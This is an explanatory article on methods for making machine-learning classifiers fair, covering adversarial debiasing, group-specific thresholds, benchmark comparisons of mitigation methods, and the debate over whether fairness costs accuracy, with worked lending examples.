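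The random mixture is provably nearly as accurate as any classifier of its type that meets the constraints, and it provably comes close to meeting them on new data. For most types of model, the sampling error halves when a group has four times as many people, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best possible model in every round. Real learning algorithms often find only a good one, and the hardness result of Woodworth and colleagues suggests that this will remain true for some datasets.

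The method works for demographic parity, equalised odds, equal opportunity and several other metrics, but not for predictive parity or calibration. It requires knowing in advance which people a constraint covers, such as everyone in group A who repaid, but for predictive parity those people change whenever the classifier does. Benger and Ligett's 2026 algorithm, described in the first section, is designed for metrics of that kind.

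### Adversarial debiasing

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) replaces the fixed penalty with a second model, the adversary, that learns to guess a person's group from the main model's output. If the adversary does no better than guessing from group sizes alone, the output contains no usable information about group membership.

The metric determines what data the adversary receives. For demographic parity, it receives only the main model's score. For equalised odds, it also receives the true outcome, so the score helps it predict the group only if the score contains information about the group that the outcome does not. For equal opportunity, the researchers train it only on people with a positive outcome.

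Both models learn at the same time in small steps. If P is the main model's prediction error and V the adversary's error, the main model moves against the direction

∇P − proj(∇P onto ∇V) − α∇V

The first term alone would be ordinary training. The second removes any part of the step that would change the adversary's error, so that better predictions do not make the group easier to guess. The third moves the model in the direction that increases the adversary's error, and α sets the strength of this term.

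Zhang and colleagues show the effect on invented data with two columns, the group r (0 or 1) and a noisy measurement u, which averages one point higher in group 1. An ordinary model gives both columns positive weights, roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. A model trained with the adversary learns roughly 0.6u − 0.6r plus a constant, and subtracting r from u cancels the one-point difference between the groups. As in the car-insurance example, the model needs the protected attribute to remove the disparity.

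Zhang and colleagues prove that the final model meets the metric if both models converge and the adversary is optimal. They acknowledge that neural networks rarely satisfy the mathematical conditions for part of this proof, and that getting the two models to converge is hard. On the Adult dataset, they brought the error rates for men and women to within about 1 percentage point of each other. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021), which deals with language data, reports that adversarial methods remove only part of the bias and are often unstable. It proposes using several adversaries, each encouraged to detect different traces of the protected attribute.

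Researchers can also apply an adversary to the data instead of the decisions. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses one to produce new records for third parties whose aims nobody knows in advance. These third parties are much like the lender in Zemel and colleagues' scheme.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Post-processing starts from a finished score and chooses a threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, state the problem with an allowance r for the remaining gap. For two groups it is

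minimise the error over t_A and t_B, subject to |TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ r and |FPR_A − FPR_B| ≤ r

The bank first needs a sample of people whose scores, groups and outcomes it knows. For each group, it calculates the false positive rate and the true positive rate at every possible threshold. Plotted against each other, these pairs form the group's ROC curve. Suppose the bank's score predicts repayment better in group A and gives these results:

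| | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Group A, threshold 55% | 20% | 74% |
| Group A, threshold 40% | 30% | 80% |
| Group B, threshold 50% | 20% | 70% |

If r is zero and the bank uses the 50% threshold for group B, it needs rates of exactly 20% and 70% in group A too. No single threshold gives those rates, because group A's curve lies above that point. Hardt and colleagues' solution is for the bank to lend to everyone in group A who scores above 70%, lend to nobody who scores below 40%, and toss a coin for each person in between. This has the same effect as using each threshold half the time, so the resulting rates are the averages of the rates at the two thresholds, 20% and 70%.

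The lottery deliberately makes decisions about group A worse. With a threshold of 55%, the bank could have lent to 74% of group A's good borrowers at the same false positive rate, and nobody in group B benefits from the loss. If the bank allows a gap of 5 percentage points, it can use fixed thresholds of 55% and 50% instead of a lottery. Cruz and Hardt give a similar example with the same allowance. They turn the general problem into a linear programme, a kind of optimisation that standard software solves efficiently, and their method works for more than two groups. Equal opportunity never needs a lottery if scores vary continuously, because some threshold in each group gives the required rate.

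An institution that buys a system giving only a yes or a no can still post-process the system's decisions. It chooses the probability of selecting a person after a yes and after a no in each of two groups. Choosing these four probabilities is also a linear programme, but this method cannot use the information in the scores.

### When thresholds lose nothing

Hardt and colleagues prove that, with a perfect score, post-processing is no less accurate than a method that takes fairness into account during training, even though post-processing uses only a person's score and group. A perfect score is a person's true chance of repaying given everything in their record, including their group.

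The argument starts with the most accurate rule that meets the metric, which may use the whole record. Suppose an applicant in group A has a score of 70%. The bank draws a random record from the people in group A with the same score and applies the rule to that record instead of the applicant's own. Since everyone in this pool has the same chance of repaying, the swap doesn't change the overall accuracy or any metric calculated from decisions, outcomes and groups. The bank now has an equally good rule that uses only score and group. For equalised odds, it can write such a rule as score thresholds, with a lottery where necessary.

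Real scores are not perfect, so Hardt and colleagues add a bound:

expected loss with thresholds ≤ expected loss of the best fair rule + 2√2 × d

Among people in the same group with the same outcome, the share above a threshold can differ between the real score and the perfect score. The largest such difference, across all thresholds, groups and outcomes, is d. If d is one percentage point, thresholds lose at most about 2.8 points of accuracy. This guarantee is loose, given that many methods in the FairGround tests changed the results by one point or less. Nobody can calculate d for a real bank, because nobody knows the perfect score.

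Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases where post-processing fails badly. Suppose half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, so nearly everyone in group A repays and nearly everyone in group B defaults. Having a steady job matches the outcome 90% of the time. A classifier trained only to minimise errors will lend to everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Its decisions contain no information about who within a group will repay, so post-processing them to meet equalised odds means treating everyone alike, which is right half the time. Lending to everyone with a steady job would have met equalised odds and been right 90% of the time.

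This does not contradict the theorem, because the classifier gave only a yes or a no. With the same figures, the perfect scores in group A are about 99% for people with a steady job and 68% for those without one. In group B they are about 32% and 1%. Thresholds of 80% in group A and 20% in group B select exactly the people with steady jobs. An institution that plans to post-process should therefore keep the scores.

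Keeping the scores does not help in Woodworth and colleagues' other example, where the model may use only one column. Training selects the group column because it is the best single predictor, so the information about jobs is lost before post-processing begins. After post-processing, the average squared error is 0.25, the same as for guessing, while a model that used the job column would have had an error of 0.09. A bank that insists on a very simple model could face a mild version of this problem.

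Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of training. They recommend training with an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then using the other half to adjust the decisions. The adjustment involves only four probabilities, so its guarantee on new data does not weaken as the model becomes more complex. Their examples prove what can happen, but Cruz and Hardt report seeing nothing of the kind in their experiments on census data.

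### What each method needs

An institution's choice of method depends partly on what it has access to. A bank that buys its scores from another company cannot retrain the model, but it can set its own thresholds. Defrance and colleagues note that a post-processing method for yes-or-no decisions works equally well on tables, images and text, because it adjusts only the model's outputs. Its main drawback is that the bank must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and that information may be unavailable or unlawful to use.

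All the methods here need the protected attribute for the people in the sample used to build or adjust the model. Working without it was still an open problem when Agarwal and colleagues wrote their paper.

| Method | Original training data | Control of training | Protected attribute at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing, massaging, sampling | Yes | Only the data or weights | No |
| Learned fair representations | Yes | Only the data | Only if the encoding differs by group |
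| Penalty terms | Yes | Yes, including the quantity minimised | Optional |
| Reductions | Yes | Repeated training with new weights | Optional |
| Adversarial debiasing | Yes | Yes, including each training step | Optional, but often used |
| Group thresholds | No, only scores, groups and outcomes for a sample | No | Yes |

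## Do the newer algorithms beat the simple ones?

Newer algorithms usually don't beat the simple ones on tabular data about people, like the bank's. When researchers test many mitigation methods under the same conditions, no newer algorithm wins consistently. In an experiment with 11,000 models, taking the most accurate model and setting a separate threshold for each group matched or beat every rival at equalising error rates. Newer methods can look better in the papers that propose them, partly because many comparisons put the simple method at a disadvantage and partly because researchers have a lot of freedom in how they measure fairness.

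### Results that depend on the split

Researchers normally divide a dataset at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. With only one split, they cannot tell how much the result depends on who ended up in each part. For *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues therefore repeated every test on ten random splits, training on two thirds of the data each time.

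Friedler and colleagues compared four fairness-aware methods with ordinary models on Adult, German Credit, two versions of COMPAS, and data on 118 firefighters whose promotion exam led to a US Supreme Court case. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. The same method could also give very different fairness results from one train-test split to the next. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, one method seemed to offer the best balance of fairness and accuracy, but its results varied so much that they thought it might be a poor choice.

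Data preparation also affected the results. One preprocessing method, when paired with a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier), became consistently more accurate once the researchers merged all the less privileged groups into one. The choice of metric mattered less than they had expected, because metrics calculated from selection rates tended to move together, as did most of those calculated from error rates. The researchers recommend that papers report results for several data splits and more than one way of preparing the data, and that people propose a new metric only if it behaves differently from existing ones.

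Some of the instability is sampling noise, since a third of 118 firefighters is only about 39 people. The comparison included no post-processing method, so it could not show whether setting a separate threshold for each group would have done better.

### How often seventeen methods helped

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They applied 17 methods to five datasets, which gave eight tasks because some datasets have two protected attributes. They used seven learning algorithms and repeated each combination 50 times.

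The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases, averaged over four metrics. They narrowed the gap in selection rates in 59% of cases, but the gap in overall error rates in only 24%. They also significantly reduced predictive performance in 53% of cases, averaged over 11 measures, and accuracy in 66%.

A method can always close a gap by making the model useless, for instance by turning everyone down. To detect this, Chen and colleagues compared each method with a crude baseline, which replaces a random 10% of the ordinary model's decisions with the most common outcome, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. As more people get the same answer, the gap shrinks and performance falls. A method achieves a good trade-off if it loses less performance than the baseline for the same reduction in the gap.

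By that standard the most dependable method was reweighing, from 2012. It achieved a good trade-off in 50% of runs and improved both fairness and performance in another 27%. Learned fair representations improved fairness more often than any other method, but caused a large drop in performance in 89% of cases. Fairway, a 2020 method that removes ambiguous training records and then searches for a balance between accuracy and fairness, had the best trade-off most often, but in only 30% of scenarios, compared with 13% for reweighing.

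Across all methods, fairness and performance both got worse in 25% of runs. This figure overstates how often methods fail at their own task, because Chen and colleagues also judged each method on metrics it was not designed for. For example, one method reverses borderline decisions until selection rates match. It made both fairness and accuracy worse in only 1.3% of runs when fairness was measured by selection rates, but in 22.6% when it was measured by a mixture of true and false positive rates.

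Post-processing for equalised odds did badly, achieving the best trade-off in only 4% of scenarios. But the researchers used the IBM toolkit's version, which randomly reverses finished yes-or-no decisions instead of setting thresholds on scores.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Cruz and Hardt argue that many papers underrated post-processing because of two mistakes. The first was comparing methods that left different gaps between groups' error rates. Papers typically used group thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, while the rival methods usually left a gap. Exact equality reduces accuracy more than near-equality does, so the thresholds looked worse than they were. The linear programme described in the previous section corrects this by finding the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

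The other mistake was to compare methods built on different models. If researchers build a new fairness method on a strong learning algorithm but apply the simpler method, setting thresholds, to the scores of a weak one, the new method may perform better only because its scores are better.

Cruz and Hardt correct for this with a procedure they call unprocessing. They take a model trained to be fair and reset its group thresholds to minimise errors, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

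Suppose, with invented figures, that a new method is 78% accurate with a gap of 5 percentage points. An ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and exact equalised odds would reduce its accuracy to 76%. The new method looks like a useful compromise because the ordinary model has not yet been tested at the same 5-point gap. When researchers unprocess the new method, its accuracy rises only to 79%, so its scores are worse than the ordinary model's. They then set thresholds on the ordinary model that allow a gap of 5 points and get 78.5%, which is more accurate than the new method at the same gap. If unprocessing had raised the new method to 82%, it would have been sensible to keep its scores and set thresholds on those.

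### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. Four were ordinary algorithms with no fairness method: gradient boosting (which builds many small decision trees in sequence), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 either used a form of gradient boosting with built-in fairness constraints or paired one of the four ordinary algorithms with a filter that removes correlations with the protected attribute, learned fair representations, or one of the two versions of the reductions approach.

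They trained each combination 50 times with different settings, which gave 1,000 models per test. They ran 11 tests: the five folktables tasks with four racial groups, the same five with only white and black people, and a survey of medical care with three groups. In each test they used validation data to pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of its fairness. They then set thresholds on that model for every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 models on new data.

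In all 11 tests, the thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of statistical error. They are also much faster to compute, usually taking a few seconds once the scores are available, while the main reductions method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

With four racial groups, the most accurate model was plain gradient boosting on two of the five tasks and gradient boosting combined with a fairness method on the other three. Where fairness methods helped, they did so by producing better scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that one reason may be the extra computing that some of these methods use.

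The experiment has several limits:

- It covers only tables, and only equal error rates. A bank that wants predictive parity or calibration learns nothing from it.
- Hundreds of papers claim to improve on post-processing, but few come with usable software, so the rivals represent only five fairness methods.
- With two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 10 points on four of the five tasks, and below 1 point on two of them. Those tests left little for any method to fix.
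- The medical survey has 49,075 people and gave much less certain results than the larger datasets. Cruz and Hardt suspect that scores learned from smaller datasets may be further from perfect, which would weaken the theoretical case for thresholds.
- The result doesn't help a bank that cannot use the protected attribute when it makes decisions.

Hardt also helped invent the post-processing method that performed best. The researchers have published their code and the results for every model, so others can check the finding.

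### Later tests

Later work mostly qualifies this result. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) compares its own post-processing method with in-processing. In-processing could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases it could not reduce the gaps as much, especially when there were more than two possible outcomes. The likely reason is that a computer can solve the post-processing problem exactly, while training under fairness constraints often stops short of the best solution. A bank that accepts a moderate gap might therefore prefer in-processing. But if the higher accuracy comes from better scores, the bank could set thresholds on those scores instead.

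In Cruz and Hardt's tests on tabular data, in-processing did not typically give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In his 2026 thesis, Ferrara still takes the older view that it typically does, reasonably expecting an advantage from training the model for both at once.

Evidence from images, which Cruz and Hardt left out, points in a similar direction. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested image models on seven datasets and also tested models that combine images with text. A carefully tuned ordinary model could match or surpass the specialised fairness methods, and no method was best on every dataset. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique not designed for fairness, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. However, the researchers used one criterion to select the best ordinary model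 and another to select the best version of each fairness method, which weakens the comparison.

### When thresholds widen the gap

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested only group thresholds, using the popular software package Fairlearn. He applied them to up to three learning algorithms in each of eight evaluations, giving 21 cases covering criminal justice, lending, law school, health care and other fields. His main measure was the difference in selection rates between the most and least favoured groups.

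The thresholds, set to achieve demographic parity, reduced this gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had started above 20 percentage points. In the other five, they also reduced the gap when Narla changed how he measured it or where he chose the thresholds. They widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it had started below 5 points.

| Data and learning algorithm | Gap before and after, as first measured | Gap before and after, with the check |
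|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 |
| Folktables, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Folktables, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 |
| Student maths results, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 |

In the first four rows, the check leaves out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The COMPAS test data include seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one has a selection rate of either 0% or 100%, so a single person can determine the whole gap. Leaving out the small groups removes only 8 of 1,235 people in COMPAS and 30 of 20,000 in folktables.

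The gap in the last row has a different cause. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records he used to train the model. A random forest nearly memorises its training records, so it scores them far more confidently than it scores new people, and thresholds chosen on those records do not suit new people. When he chose the thresholds on records the model had not seen, the gap almost disappeared.

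Both checks are sound practice, but Narla needed a different check for different failures. Choosing new thresholds on unseen records also gave smaller improvements for the other two learning algorithms. Two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data. Removing the duplicate lowers the original count to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version is kept.

The finding about small starting gaps is weaker. In one of the three cases that got worse, the gap rose from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two come from a dataset of farm loans, where the larger change was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. All four cases depend on a single random seed, so these changes could be noise of the kind that Friedler and colleagues found.

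A model may also get worse as the gap between groups narrows. In one lending dataset, gradient boosting originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The new thresholds made the two rates almost equal, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall. The true rate was 20%. Part of this increase is unrelated to fairness, because the software was also optimising a different measure of accuracy from the original model. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), which tested eight mitigation methods on tabular data, describes a related problem in which one group's gain tends to be another's loss.

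### Language models as a mitigation method

Some researchers now use a language model to make the prediction. They turn each row of the table into a sentence and give the model a few examples with known outcomes. To improve fairness, they choose these examples carefully, for instance by including equal numbers from each group.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods that prompt a language model with eight older ones, on six tasks drawn from Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of 30,000 credit customers. The prompted methods used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 16 examples in each prompt. On average, the older methods left gaps between groups that were 48% smaller in selection rates and 60% smaller in true positive rates, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. They were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons and predicted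 significantly better in 20 of 24.

Some individual results for language models were better than these averages. With sex as the protected attribute on Adult, the method that used a genetic search to pick its examples left smaller gaps than the older methods did on average, although its accuracy was slightly lower (81.7% against 83.4%).

When the Adult tests were repeated with four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both since superseded), the older methods still did significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Training a language model on the whole dataset, instead of showing it 16 examples, helped considerably but gave no significant advantage in fairness over the older methods.

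Earlier papers on these methods had reported much better results. Li and colleagues trace part of the difference to the test data. Those papers used artificially balanced samples, with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of high and low earners within each sex. When Li and colleagues used random samples of the same size instead, the gap in selection rates rose by 138% and the gap in true positive rates by 50%.

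Testing a model on a balanced sample can remove the gap in selection rates between men and women without any change to the model. In Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than the cut-off. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes. On the real population, it selects about 25.5% of men (0.31 × 60% + 0.69 × 10%) and 15.5% of women, a gap of 10 points. On a balanced sample, where half of each sex earns more than the cut-off, it selects 35% of both.

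True positive rates do not depend on base rates in this way, so the increase in that gap needs another explanation. Small group sizes are probably part of it. A random sample of 512 people from Adult contains fewer than 20 high-earning women, while a balanced one contains 128. Since the metric ignores the direction of a gap, chance variation in a small group tends to make the measured gap larger.

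### One model, twenty-eight scores

The same algorithm produces 210 results on Bank Marketing when tested with three fairness metrics, ten random splits and the seven ways of preparing the dataset described earlier. A researcher who wants a good result therefore has many to choose from, and most papers report only a few. Researchers need not intend to mislead anyone, because each choice can seem reasonable and it is easier to stop at a favourable one.

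*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) measures how much such choices matter with a multiverse analysis, a technique from psychology. The researcher lists every decision that could reasonably have been made differently, runs every combination, and reports all the results. Readers can then see whether a published figure is typical or an outlier.

Their example uses the folktables task of predicting who has public health insurance, with race as the protected attribute. They varied nine design decisions, such as whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, how to divide age into bands and which learning algorithm to use. This produced 61,440 combinations. They measured unfairness as the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two groups, and the results ranged from 0 to 1, the metric's full range.

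The most influential decision, which papers rarely discuss, was whether the random split should preserve the mix of outcomes or racial groups in both parts of the data. On its own it accounted for 37.5% of the variation in fairness, and its interaction with the selection threshold accounted for another 31%. The choice of learning algorithm, by itself, was not among the ten largest effects. None of these models used a fairness method, so the analysis does not show how the size of a mitigation algorithm's effect would compare.

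Simson and colleagues then kept the models fixed and varied only the evaluation. They compared every racial group separately or merged all minorities into one, kept or excluded small groups, and tested on everyone or on a subset such as the residents of Los Angeles. These choices gave 28 ways to score the same model. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. The researchers call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking". It does not require changing the metric, unlike the fairness washing that Putman and colleagues describe.

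The range is probably this wide largely because some groups are very small. The smallest of the nine racial categories contains 0.01% of the people in the data, so its error rates can easily be 0% or 100%, as with the single Native American defendant in Narla's test. Some of the 28 evaluations are also hard to defend. For example, a careful reviewer would question a national model tested only in Los Angeles. The analysis covers one task, and it shows that fairness hacking would be easy, but not that researchers often do it.

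Running every combination takes a lot of computing, but a sample may be enough. When Simson and colleagues used a random 1% of their combinations, they identified the most important decisions almost perfectly, although the ranking of the minor ones became unreliable. Someone still has to decide which options to include. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes a later experiment in which members of the public helped make these design choices. Their choices generally led to models that were fair and performed well, and were particularly good at keeping small groups in the data.

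## Does fairness have to cost accuracy?

A fairness constraint cannot raise the highest accuracy a model could reach on a given set of records, but it may reduce accuracy only slightly, depending on the metric. The measured reduction is only as reliable as the recorded outcomes.

### Why a constraint cannot improve the best model

Suppose a bank could list every possible decision rule, with each rule's accuracy on the same applicants and the same recorded outcomes. A fairness constraint removes some rules from the list. If the most accurate rule meets the constraint, the bank loses nothing. If it doesn't, the bank has to use a rule that is at best equally accurate. With H for all the rules and F for those that meet the constraint:

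highest accuracy in F ≤ highest accuracy in H

Training rarely finds the best rule on the list, so a constraint can sometimes push a model towards a better one. Narla found one small example in his tests of group thresholds, where a COMPAS model became slightly more accurate. His other results show how much the cost can vary. On FairGround data, three learning algorithms each closed 96% to 97% of the gap in selection rates. Gradient boosting lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy and logistic regression 14.8, but the random forest lost only 1.0. (Some of this loss arose because the software was also optimising a different measure of accuracy.)

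A constraint can also help when the training records are wrong. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that under several kinds of bias in the training data, requiring equal opportunity recovers the classifier that is most accurate on the true outcomes. Suppose a lender wrongly recorded a random third of one group's good borrowers as defaulters. A model trained on these records would score an applicant from that group at only 47% if their true chance of repaying was 70%, and a 50% cut-off would exclude them. But the good borrowers with correct records are still a random sample of the group's good borrowers, so the true positive rate calculated from them is right on average. If the best model would have equal true positive rates, requiring them in training can recover it.

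### What equal selection costs the bank

The invented bank from the first section makes the right decision about 160 of its 200 applicants, an accuracy of 80%. It accepts 56 people in group A and 44 in group B. To reach demographic parity at 50 each, it rejects 6 of the accepted applicants in group A and accepts 6 of the rejected ones in group B, choosing them at random.

Of the 56 selected applicants in group A, 48 would repay. The 6 newly rejected applicants therefore include, on average, 5.14 good borrowers and 0.86 defaulters, so the bank makes 4.29 fewer correct decisions. In group B, 8 of the 56 rejected applicants would repay, and accepting 6 of them also reduces the number of correct decisions by 4.29. Accuracy falls to (160 − 8.57)/200, or 75.7%.

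A bank with scores could do better by changing the decisions it was least sure about. If the 6 people in group A each had a 60% chance of repaying and the 6 in group B a 40% chance, each change would reduce the number of correct decisions by 0.2 on average. Accuracy would fall by 1.2 points instead of 4.3.

Now suppose that 20 of the 60 recorded defaults in group B are recording errors, spread evenly over selected and rejected applicants. Of the 44 people the bank originally selected in group B, 36 would really repay, as would 24 of the 56 it rejected. The decisions are the same as before, but their accuracy is different:

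| Outcomes used | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 80.0% | 75.7% | 4.3 points |
| Corrected | 74.0% | 71.4% | 2.6 points |

The errors also hid an unfairness. The bank met equal opportunity exactly on the recorded outcomes, with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. On the corrected outcomes, the same decisions gave group B a rate of only 60%, 20 points below group A's. Equalising the selection rates reduces this gap to about 7 points.

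Correcting the records makes the loss smaller but doesn't remove it. The loss would disappear only if 50 of the 60 recorded defaults were wrong. If the bank had instead recorded defaulters in group B as repaying, the true loss would be larger than the measured one. A real bank does not know which records are wrong, so it cannot do this calculation without assumptions about them.

### The dispute over the trade-off

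Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that researchers who present fairness and accuracy as competing goals rely on assumptions they seldom state. One is that the recorded outcomes are correct. American lenders have a history of denying loans to qualified black applicants and marking them as likely defaulters. If accuracy means agreement with such records, some of the accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer is just agreement with past discrimination.

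Cooper and Abrams also object to the phrase "cost of fairness" because it implies that only fairness needs justifying, when one could equally speak of the cost of accuracy. They question the popular remedy of collecting more data about disadvantaged groups, since this can mean more surveillance of people the authorities already watch closely. They recommend that researchers state such assumptions and check whether their conclusions still hold when the assumptions change.

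Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, try to show that the measured loss of accuracy depends on the outcome that predictions are compared with. They trained models to reproduce COMPAS's own high-risk and low-risk ratings, then applied a demographic parity constraint. Accuracy in matching the ratings fell by 31% for black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. But when they compared the predictions with records of who reoffended within two years, the number of reoffenders rated low-risk had fallen from 90 to 3. They conclude that the constraint does not reduce "the type of accuracy that matters".

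The article's own figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The number of people wrongly rated high-risk rose from 231 to 421, and total errors rose from 321 to 424. The follow-up records are also based on arrests, which the article itself describes as biased.

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, reply to Cooper and Abrams. They point out that the differences between groups exist whether or not the problem is described as a trade-off. If groups repay at different rates and the records are sound, an accurate model will select them at different rates, and only deliberate inaccuracy can change that. If a fairness constraint appears to raise accuracy in such a population, they believe the sample was unrepresentative.

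Poe and El Mestari call the trade-off between fairness and accuracy "an existential threat" to fair machine learning. People most want these methods where the gaps between groups are largest, but closing larger gaps requires a model to depart further from the data. They argue that at some point a quota would work just as well.

This argument is sound for demographic parity when the records are accurate. But Poe and El Mestari treat all fairness metrics as requiring similar outcomes, and equalised odds does not require similar selection rates. The invented bank's two groups have base rates of 60% and 40%, yet it meets equalised odds without losing any of its original 80% accuracy. The comparison with a quota is also too strong. A quota sets how many people to select from each group, but the bank still needs a way to choose them. With 50 loans per group, its adjusted decisions are right 75.7%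 of the time, while drawing names at random would be right 50% of the time.

Poe and El Mestari also ran experiments on three invented datasets to show how much preprocessing methods distort the data when they make groups more alike. They did not measure the accuracy of any trained model, so the experiments give little evidence of how much these methods reduce accuracy.

### Which metrics have a built-in cost

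When base rates differ, equalised odds allows a perfect predictor but demographic parity does not. At the invented bank, a perfect predictor would select 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. Selecting 50 from each group instead would require 10 wrong decisions in each, so accuracy would fall from 100% to 90%.

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, estimate the highest possible accuracy at each permitted gap. They use the fact that a group's accuracy depends only on its base rate p, its true positive rate (TPR) and its true negative rate (TNR), the share of negative cases that the model rejects:

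accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

One estimate of the highest accuracy possible under a fairness limit assumes that no fairness method can beat ordinary training, either overall or within a group. It then searches for the combination of rates that gives the highest accuracy without exceeding the permitted gap between groups. On Adult, COMPAS and a collection of celebrity photographs, this maximum barely falls as the permitted gap shrinks under equalised odds, but it drops noticeably under demographic parity.

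Arithmetic partly explains why the ceiling is flat. Suppose ordinary models were 82% accurate in group A and 78% in group B. With the bank's base rates, a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70% in both groups would produce those accuracies and satisfy equalised odds. But a model with those rates may not exist. The ceiling therefore shows that equalised odds need not reduce accuracy in principle. Cruz and Hardt measured their frontier on trained models, so it is better evidence of what a bank could achieve.

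### Evidence from public programmes

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured how much accuracy was lost by making models fairer in four settings where an organisation can help only a limited number of people or projects. Three were real projects with government agencies. The fourth combined public data from DonorsChoose, a charity through which people donate to school classrooms, with a hypothetical programme to help struggling appeals.

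| Setting | What the model looks for | Number selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | People likely to be jailed within a year | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Buildings likely to have a violation | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Student support, El Salvador | Students likely to drop out | 10,000 | Students old for their grade, and others |
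| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | Appeals likely to miss their target | 1,000 | Schools with more and fewer poor pupils |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, and fairness by comparing groups' true positive rates, here the share of people in need whom the programme would reach. In Kansas, the ordinary models' true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity was as large as 250%. The researchers then used data from one period to set a separate threshold for each group, and tested those thresholds on data from a later period.

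The thresholds greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any setting. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). With only five to ten test periods per setting, the lack of significance is weak evidence that fairness did not reduce precision, and the small size of the changes is better evidence. Results for Hispanic people in Kansas, who were about 11% of each test group, varied more than those for black people.

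The loss of accuracy may have been small because the lists were short. Near the top of a ranking, people just above and just below the cut-off are about equally likely to need help. Suppose a programme replaces 50 people on a list of 500, and that 60% of those it removes and 57% of those it adds need help. The new list includes only 1.5 fewer people who need help, which lowers precision by 0.3 points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses of accuracy where an organisation can select many more people, or where a model predicts much worse for one group than for another. They also tested only one kind of fairness metric.

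Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, derive limits on how much accuracy can be lost to fairness when the number of people selected is fixed. The fewer decisions an institution has to change, the less its accuracy can fall. The bank changed 12 of 200 decisions, so it could not have lost more than 6 points. This kind of limit doesn't help with precision on a short list, because fairness could in theory require replacing everyone on the list. The short lists therefore did not guarantee the small changes that Rodolfa and colleagues measured.

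In a much larger study, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used data on 26 million sales to examine property taxes, which American counties base on estimates of each home's value. When assessors know little about a home, their estimates drift towards the local average, so they tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. With a 1% tax, the first owner pays 1.5% of the home's true value and the second pays 0.9%.

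Smith and colleagues simulated assessments using only three facts about each property, then using all the available data. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. In another test, they added census data on neighbourhoods to the assessments already in use. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of them.

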